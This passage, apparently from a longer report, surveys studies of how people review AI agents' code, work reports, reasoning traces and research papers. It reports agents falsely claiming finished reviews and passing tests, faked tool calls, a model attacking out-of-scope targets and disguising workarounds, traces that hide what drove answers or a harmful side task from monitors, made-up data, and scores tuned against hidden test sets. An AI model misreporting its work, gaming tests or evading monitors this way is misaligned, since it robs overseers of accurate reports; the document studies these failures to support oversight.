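There is some evidence that AI-written code gets more human attention. At the same company, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labelled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. So a typical AI-written change could receive slightly more discussion than a comparable human one, even as the company overall reviewed a smaller share of its code.

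*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports a similar difference in public projects, where conversations had 11.8% more comments when people reviewed an agent's code than when they reviewed human code. The baseline was 1.76 comments per conversation, so this is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, the agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it could not create one, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering.

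These conversations also exist only because somebody commented, so they can show how long a discussion lasts once it begins, but not how many diffs people never opened. Just 6,519 of the study's 278,790 conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code.

### Handing the reading to another program

Automated reviewers could in principle make up for missing human ones. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated reviewers improve reviews, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. The study divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer took part, after the first language-model reviewer joined, and after the first agent reviewer joined. An agent reviewer can also look up other files and run tools before it comments.

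Projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, or moved quickly to agents, reached decisions faster in the third period. Projects that rushed to adopt the simpler language-model reviewers showed more signs of poor review. No combination of people and AI reviewers consistently beat human-only review on both speed and quality, and most combinations carried a higher risk of poor review.

Zhong and colleagues measure review speed by dividing the time to a decision by the number of changed lines, so a large change that takes two days counts as faster than a small one that takes the same time. Agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, which could explain some of the apparent speed of those reviews. To measure quality, the study counts six warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines, a missing explanation or a delay of more than two days. These signs describe the review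 process, so a review with none of them can still miss a bug.

Developers often ignore what automated reviewers write. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended with its first comment. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code edits that agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written the code.

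### Inside the companies that build AI

Most of these figures come from public GitHub projects, so we can't establish from them how AI developers review changes to their own models and training code. That code is mostly private. Employees review it under company rules, with tools and models that outsiders may not have, and a mistake can do far more harm than one in a hobby project. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a closer comparison because it had paid reviewers and few limits on AI use, but it built customer-support software rather than AI models.

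AI writes a large share of the code at such companies. Zhong and colleagues cite 75% of new code at Google, while *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, published four months earlier, cites about 30% for both Google and Microsoft. The two figures may be based on different definitions, so the difference between them is a poor guide to how fast the share is growing. Neither figure measures how much of that code people read.

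Google's default rule of one approval per change does not show how much of the code reviewers read. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment both before and after the mandate, so a count of approvals would have missed the fall in written feedback. There is some evidence that people at Google still review enough code for it to slow them down. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team in Google's Office of the CTO where people and agents work together, and where reviewing and integrating code has replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

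## Change descriptions, work reports and reasoning traces

A reviewer who has no time to read a diff can still read the text that comes with it. An agent usually writes a description of the change it proposes and, when it finishes a task, a work report summarizing what it did. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they write while working, before they answer or act. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which developers described supervising agents after the fact, through the agents' outputs, rationales and change summaries.

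### What a rationale adds to the diff

In the brief-answers example, the `shorten` function could come with this description:

> Long replies cost too much, so this change has the model shorten any reply over 100 words. A limit in the system prompt did not work reliably, and cutting replies off at the hundredth word left sentences unfinished. Long replies will now take about two seconds longer.

The diff contains none of this except the 100-word limit. The description adds the intent, two options the author rejected, and a known drawback. Knowing that the aim was to save money also lets a reviewer spot a flaw that the code alone would not reveal. The model now writes two replies instead of one, so costs will probably rise.

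However, an agent may write in a description that it tried a limit in the system prompt when it never did. A model generates a description in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the text to match the change. A false sentence in a description doesn't cause an error the way a call to a nonexistent function does in Python. The same is true of AI-written research papers and of the accounts some models learn to give of their own weight changes.

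A reviewer can check the word limit in the diff and measure the delay by running the code. They need a record of the agent's work to check whether it tried the other two options. Only the person who asked for the change can confirm that cost was the reason.

People who skip these checks can be misled by even a short text. Yang and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which a participant relied on an AI-written code comment that described behaviour the code did not have.

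### How often descriptions misstate the change

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. They gave each pull request a similarity score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type part measures whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, so a description that mentions new tests loses points if no test file changed. The last part measures whether the description's wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix.

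To decide which scores were too low, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. A cut-off of 0.61 best separated the misaligned ones from the rest. Of all 23,247 pull requests, 406 (1.7%) fell below it. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406.

In the hand-labelled sample, this score found only 55% of the misaligned pull requests, and 74% of those it flagged were misaligned. If both figures held for the whole collection, the real rate would be about 2.4%, but this is a rough estimate because the researchers spread the sample across agents, tasks and scores instead of drawing it at random. The score also can't detect specific false statements. A description of `shorten` that promised "no reply will exceed 100 words" could have a suitable length and mention the right files but still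 be wrong, because the second version may also exceed the limit.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partially or fully misaligned pull requests by type of misalignment. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. A reviewer can easily discover that a described change was not made by looking for it in the diff. Omissions are more of a problem for a reviewer who uses the description to decide which files to read, since it doesn't mention the extra changes.

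Projects merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Merging took an average of 55.8 hours for the highly inconsistent ones and 16.0 hours for the others. Both associations remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But bad descriptions may not have caused the rejections. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests were unfinished and that nobody would have merged them whatever their descriptions said. Projects merged only eight of Copilot's 234 highly inconsistent pull requests. The difference in merge time is based on just 115 merged pull requests from the highly inconsistent group, 77 of them by OpenAI Codex.

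Ogenrwot and Businge got a more favourable result from the same dataset. They used two language models trained on code to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two lists were. Similarity for agents' merged pull requests averaged 0.94 with one model and 0.83 with the other, slightly above the 0.93 and 0.78 for people's.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) had a model write a new message for each commit from the diff alone, then compared it with the original. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents' messages and 0.68 for people's. People scored slightly higher on summaries of whole pull requests, at 0.88 against 0.86, but this measure compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code.

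These results are compatible with Gong and colleagues' findings. An average over thousands of pull requests barely changes if 2% of the descriptions are badly wrong, and Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged changes, which excludes most of the worst cases. Similarity also measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether one describes the other accurately. "Limits every reply to 100 words" and "asks the model to limit replies to 100 words" would get nearly the same score, although only the second is true of `shorten`. With Ogenrwot and Businge's first model, no agent pull request scored below 0.72, so even a poor description can score as similar to its diff. Pham and Ghaleb warn that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness, and they cite earlier work that found unsupported content in about 20% of model-written commit messages.

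None of these methods tests the stated reason for a change, because the diff contains nothing to compare it with.

### Reports of reviews that agents did not finish

A work report also covers actions that don't appear in the diff, such as reading a file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents describe such actions truthfully. They gave agents five reviewing tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure configuration check, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan based on a software team's backlog. Each task involved between 100 and 519 files, which together fitted into every proprietary model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The prompts asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and put no pressure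 on it to hide anything.

Eight proprietary models worked in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. This gave 1,140 runs.

The researchers recorded everything the agents' tools returned. They counted a file as touched if the agent, or any agent it had delegated work to, saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model then compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files and classified the report as disclosing the gap, omitting it or falsely claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading.

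| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap disclosed | Gap left out | False claim of a complete review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
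| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

The false claims are stronger evidence than the omissions, because an experienced engineer might also audit a service by searching for risky code instead of opening every file, and might not think to list the files they skipped. Even without the omissions, 52.8% of the incomplete runs were misleading, but the models rank differently. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest misleading share with omissions included, but all of its misleading reports contained a false claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs.

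To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that disclosed that they had left files unread missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, which the main agent starts and directs. Agents reported 69.6% of defects with delegation and 49.9% without it. Delegation also raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading from 80.7% to 93.8%. But it left far fewer reviews incomplete, so the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 in 600 runs to about 183.

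Reading a file did not guarantee an accurate report either. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, in some of the reports that approved the proof, the model restated the step correctly without mentioning the change. In those reports it also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because the scorer often can't tell finished work from a claim that it is finished. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI had blamed a similar cause for false claims by its earlier model o3. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

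The rates should not be applied to all agent work. The researchers built tasks that required long and thorough reading, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined most of the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

### False claims in everyday work

Yang and colleagues searched real conversations between developers and coding agents for unfaithful reports, in which an agent makes false or unsupported claims about its own actions and results. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven types across four categories, and a claim could belong to more than one category.

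| Category | Share of claims | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent pushed the work to the wrong branch | The required result and the conditions the agent tested |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", from filtered output that proved only that a check had run | The full output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One possible cause of silent audio, stated as fact | Evidence that rules out other causes |
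| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check of the previous version | Which file or version the evidence concerns |

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then pushed the changes to a branch that the pull request did not use. Evidence of partial success can make a false report more convincing. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, although one case in ten took more than half an hour.

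Because users had noticed all these errors, the cases cannot show how common they are. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 435 other reports and checked their claims against the preceding conversation and tool records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. The conversations came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

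This rate is more than 20 times the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues found for pull request descriptions. The main reason is that Gong and colleagues gave each description one coarse score, while Yang and colleagues checked individual claims and counted every report with at least one false claim. Work reports also contain more claims about results, such as whether a fix works, which reviewers can't confirm from a diff alone.

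Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra their categories as a guide for checking a report against the record of the work. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers caution that their own annotations may share some errors with the detector. The detector also needs the record of the agent's work, which a reviewer who has only a pull request may not have.

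### Checking "all tests pass"

Suppose an agent adds `shorten` to the support assistant and reports: "Replies are now limited to 100 words. All tests pass." The reviewer has the diff and this record of the agent's commands, in which `pytest` is a program that runs Python tests:

```
12  edit    answers.py        add shorten()
13  edit    test_answers.py   add a test with a stand-in model
14  run     pytest test_answers.py
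            9 passed in 0.31s
15  edit    answers.py        reword the request to the model
16  report
```

The reviewer starts with the command at step 14. It ran the tests in one file, but the project has other test files, including one for the ticketing code. The record therefore shows that nine tests passed, but not that all tests pass.

The order of the steps matters too. The agent edited `answers.py` again at step 15, so the nine passes apply to an earlier version of the code.

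Next, the reviewer checks the diff for tests that the agent deleted, skipped or weakened, since these changes can hide failures. There are none here, but the new test replaces the model with a stand-in that always returns a short sentence, so it would pass even if the real model always exceeded the limit. Neither the test nor the code supports the claim that replies are now limited to 100 words.

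Finally, the reviewer runs every test on the final version. The ticketing test fails because the shortened reply no longer ends with a ticket number. If the project uses continuous integration, the reviewer can read its test results instead and ignore the agent's sentence about tests.

An accurate report would have been: "Nine tests in test_answers.py passed before my last edit. I have not run the other tests or measured replies from the real model." Yang and colleagues recommend reports like this, which give the version checked, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified.

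The command record is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Whether a reasoning trace shows the real reason

A reasoning trace may contain doubts and rejected options that an agent leaves out of its report. It can also help a reviewer tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, simulated hacking exercises with limits on what it was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra considered the limits in every trace from one subset of runs, yet often attacked targets outside them. A reviewer who saw only the commands could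 have concluded that Astra had overlooked the limits.

But a trace is also generated text, and it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions that influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer changes to match the hint but the trace stays almost the same and doesn't mention the hint.

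The paper describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer. This requires the trace to contain enough information to determine the answer, and the model to use that information. A trace can meet the first condition but fail the second if the model takes its answer directly from the prompt and writes a plausible argument alongside it.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), three other models judged whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that mentioned the hint only to dismiss it or to check it independently did not count as faithful. The judges received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so they could have missed an admission in a longer one.

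The same problem can arise in code review. A developer might tell an agent that the database is probably making an assistant slow, and the agent might then rewrite the database code. If the agent presents the developer's guess in its trace as its own diagnosis, a reviewer may think the two reached the same conclusion independently.

Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models' explanations can omit what drove an answer. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that described reasoning traces as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

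### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra's traces

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what Astra did. Some tests inserted hints, some used problems with only a few possible solutions and had the monitor identify the steps Astra had taken, and some checked for a measurable behaviour such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor saw only the reasoning trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

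At most lengths, Astra's traces were less useful to the monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and so was its full record. Its actions and outputs alone were more useful. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the relevant evidence and were sometimes empty. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers compared longer traces of equal length.

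It remained in two sets of tests, including one on health questions that involved a patient's opinion. There the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers in this test cited the added information more often than Sol's did, so the text written for the user sometimes revealed more than the trace.

In programming tasks with no honest solution, Sol was more open in its traces about a workaround bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer who saw Astra's wording in a pull request would have little reason to look more closely.

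Astra can also control what its traces contain far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave the models instructions about the trace itself, such as to avoid certain words. Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told not to reason about one question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need that trace to reach its answer. OpenAI also found that Astra can complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning for reviewers to read.

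Traces remain useful despite this decline. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to hide a harmful side task, monitors that saw its actions did better than those that saw only its trace. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask for both traces and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, but also calls for audit methods that go beyond reading traces.

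Outside reviewers may not have access to the reasoning trace. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception before its release, had no access to Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's instead.

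## Research notes and papers, with and without the logs

An agent may justify a change with an experiment and describe that experiment in a research note or a full paper. The reviewer then has to judge whether the agent ran the experiment as described and whether the result supports the conclusion. In the brief-answers example, the note might read:

> We fine-tuned the assistant on 100 short answers. On 200 test questions, accuracy rose from 90% to 93% and the average reply length fell from 240 words to 85. We recommend the new adapter.

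A finished note like this leaves out most of the work. The agent may have trained ten adapters and discarded nine. The 200 questions may come from a larger test set with the hard ones removed. The agent may also have tried several ways of scoring answers before choosing the one in the note.

An agent can get a better score just by making more attempts. Suppose every adapter is right 90% of the time, like the old assistant, and the agent tests each one on a new set of 200 questions. Chance then moves each score by about two percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200)), and the best of ten adapters will score about 93% on average. A log with one line per attempt would show that there were ten, but the note includes only the best one.

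### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for such omissions in two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each takes a description of a research task, runs experiments and writes a complete paper. Both systems date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they ran on.

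The researchers invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data. A program had to accept or reject a sequence of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". They built a separate test for each of four pitfalls.

The first was the choice of benchmark, the dataset on which a researcher measures a method. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets. The researchers hid how hard each dataset was, but they listed an earlier best score beside each one in half of the runs. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had the earlier scores, compared with 18.0% when it did not.

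The second was data leakage. Researchers normally train a model on one set of data, use a validation set to choose between versions, and save a test set for one final measurement. A system that trains on the test set inflates its score. To detect this, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a method that did not train on them could score only about 80% or 70%.

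Neither system trained on the test data, but some runs exceeded the limit in another way. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up data, and three of those runs scored 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs. Neither of its two papers disclosed the substitution, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. In one case, the reason stated in Agent Laboratory's log was to make training or prototyping faster.

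The third pitfall was metric misuse. The task description offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. Agent Laboratory used only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the description listed it first. When the colour measure came first, it used both in 17 of 20 runs. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced both with its own measures. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems were picking measures to make their results look better, but a reader who has only the paper can't check whether they did.

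The last was picking the best run afterwards. Both systems use an internal scorer to decide which experiments to develop further or report. The researchers gave this scorer five candidates, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test results, then reversed only the test scores. A scorer that ignored test results would have chosen the original top candidate just as often. Agent Laboratory chose it in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after, and The AI Scientist v2 in 82.0% before and 31.5% after. In 49% of trials after the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training results and the best test score, which it had never chosen before. Choosing by test score inflates the reported score, for the same reason as with the best of the ten adapters.

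### An audit of the paper, then of everything

Luo and colleagues next compared what an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect from the paper alone and from the paper with its logs and code. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half of them with the pitfall, and asked the auditor to answer yes or no on whether each project had it.

The table gives accuracy and F1. Guessing would score 50% on accuracy. F1 combines the share of faulty projects that the auditor caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

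| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, paper alone | F1, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Picking the best run | 53.5% | 70.0% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.75 |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Detection of data leakage improved the most when the auditor also had the logs and code, probably because an incorrect data split is visible in the code but seldom in the text. The auditor also caught 67% of the cases of picking the best run, up from 32%.

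Even with the logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only ten projects in 100 had a pitfall, it would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others.

The experiment has other limits. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by altering the code and logs. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. A human expert might learn more from a paper than the model auditor did.

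### Where papers and files disagree

A larger study of newer agents, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also found that the supporting files matter. The researchers gave 100 research tasks, most based on recent scientific papers, to each of eight combinations of model and agent program. They sorted the failures in the resulting 800 runs into 45 patterns. Human experts labelled 50 of the runs, and an AI judge labelled all 800.

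On those 50 runs, the judge, which could open the code, logs, data and report, found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked. A language model given only the transcript in a single request found 63.5%. The judge also followed a detailed checklist and could run code, so access to the files may explain only part of the difference.

In 72.1% of the 800 runs, the judge found that the code differed from the method in the report. In 60.5%, the report contained claims that the judge could not trace to anything the agent had run. These rates include the judge's errors, which Fei and colleagues did not measure for each pattern.

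In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared texts on heredity and environment and reported a "robustness check" in which it had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from another. The code contained no catalogue, only about 20 features that the agent had scored itself. A language-model grader that did not check the report against the code gave the work full marks on every criterion.

In another run, the agent reported that a simple forecasting model had an average error of 5.95%, compared with 48.79% for a more complex neural network, and concluded that such networks were unnecessary. The code shows that only the simple model had received recent values of the quantity it had to predict, which were the most useful information available. A reviewer with the code could find this by comparing the two models' inputs.

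Sometimes the paper itself contains the warning. One agent claimed at the start of its abstract that its method had 22.4% lower error than a neural network, but wrote in its review section that the network was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable". According to the judge, agents identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected in 82.5% of the runs. A reviewer with little time might therefore benefit from reading an agent's list of limitations before its abstract.

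### How to trace a wrong number

Claims about numbers are easier to check than claims about methods, because the number should appear in a result file. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's makers released the agents' files along with the follow-ups. The makers' AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. In typical failures, an agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when it had run nine.

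To find out whether agents invent numbers or misplace them, two members of the research team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. After removing settings and extraction errors, they had 211 results and could trace 158 of them to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear in the files at all. The researchers had deliberately included many numbers that looked easy to trace. After they corrected for this, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones, and about 69% of the results in one group of papers were traceable.

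These four misplaced numbers come from the labelled papers:

| Result in the paper | What the number is in the files |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation from a different run |
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline method |
| Error of 0.144 for a control condition | The error of a different condition |
| Overhead multiplier of 1.57 | The seconds that one step took |

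To trace a number, a reviewer first checks the sentence it appears in for the experiment, model and statistic it is supposed to describe. The reviewer then searches the result files for values that round to that number, leaving out the agent's own prose and code because a number typed there is no evidence that an experiment produced it. Finally, the reviewer compares the label on each match, such as a column header or file name, with the sentence.

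It is essential to check what a matching number in the agent's files refers to. One paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. A search that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated the comparison with a program that involves no language model. It takes the words around the number in the paper and the words in the label of each matching entry, and calculates:

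score = words in common ÷ √(words in either × words around the number)

The program certifies a number only if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats the scores of ten slightly different values. For a reported entropy of 0.8749, it found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No nearby value, such as 0.8751, scored as high, so the program certified the number. The best match for 0.1000 scored 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

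The program certified 85 numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of them traceable. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable. A reviewer should therefore check an uncertified number rather than take the missing certificate as evidence of a false claim. Even a correctly placed number can come from a flawed experiment.

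The program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those seven, although the benchmark's judge had rated it almost as highly as Sol. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, and the researchers hypothesize that it checked the headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually got right, and missed the rest.

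### Results that agents selected without saying so

A correctly sourced number can still mislead if the agent chose it from many. In InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by Owen at the research organisation Epoch AI, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once selection outside the task's scope was removed.

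Fei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent using the model GLM-5.2 had to classify network traffic. It wrote a script that sent different cut-off values to the scoring service and kept whichever did best on the hidden test data. The submission log contains 128 calls. The resulting score was real, and a program that traced it to a file would have found it there, but a reviewer needs to see the other 127 calls to discount the score properly.

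### What experts can judge from the paper alone

Some failures are plain to a reader who knows the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's input data has changed in character. Claude had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

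The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found the writing hard to follow even after the research team had asked the agent for a clearer version. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

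The authors had to read only the finished papers to reach these verdicts. But they had spent months on the same questions, which few reviewers of an AI-made change will have done. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach, so Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews for others to check.

The research team read the raw model calls and the code, and learned things they could not have learned from the papers. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A subagent invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time before the final draft. The team found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in either project. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and had supplied code to reproduce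 every result.

This good record may not be typical of the model. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used, none of Opus 4.8's 15 papers passed the integrity check. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two main runs, and they told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work. The benchmark's judge also counted any mismatch between the paper and the work, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for misreporting that made a conclusion more attractive.

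### The cost of reading the logs

Logs contain far more than papers do, so they take much longer to read. The runs that Fei and colleagues studied averaged 92 steps, so at one minute per step, a person would need about an hour and a half to read one run and more than 1,200 hours to read all 800. The files can be too large even for software. The tracing program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built exceeded its time limit of 20 to 40 minutes on 15 of the 135 submissions, and another 16 exceeded the 10 gigabytes of storage available.

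None of these studies timed people auditing logs or compared auditors with and without a summary. The nearest figure is from Kirgis and colleagues, who say that in-depth grading takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. A summary would presumably save time, but one written by the agent would carry the same risk of overclaiming as a work report.

There is better evidence on how far software can narrow the search. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their program on papers that contained an average of 147 numbers each. The program certified 23% of the numbers in their held-out sample, and at that rate it would settle about 34 of the 147 and leave 113. A language model could sort the rest, but when it called such a number traceable, it was right only 80% of the time. Over the whole labelled sample, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted seven.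 When both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

AI judges also disagree with each other. When the researchers regraded 30 submissions with a different model and set-up, 12 passed the integrity check instead of six. No human expert settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

Agents could make much of this work unnecessary by recording results under descriptive labels and having a script copy each number from the result file into the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misplaced numbers they found. In the brief-answers example, the reviewer could then trace the 93% figure to a file that names the adapter and the test questions. If the same file listed every adapter the agent had trained, the reviewer could also see in a few seconds that there were ten.

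## Changes to training data and reward signals

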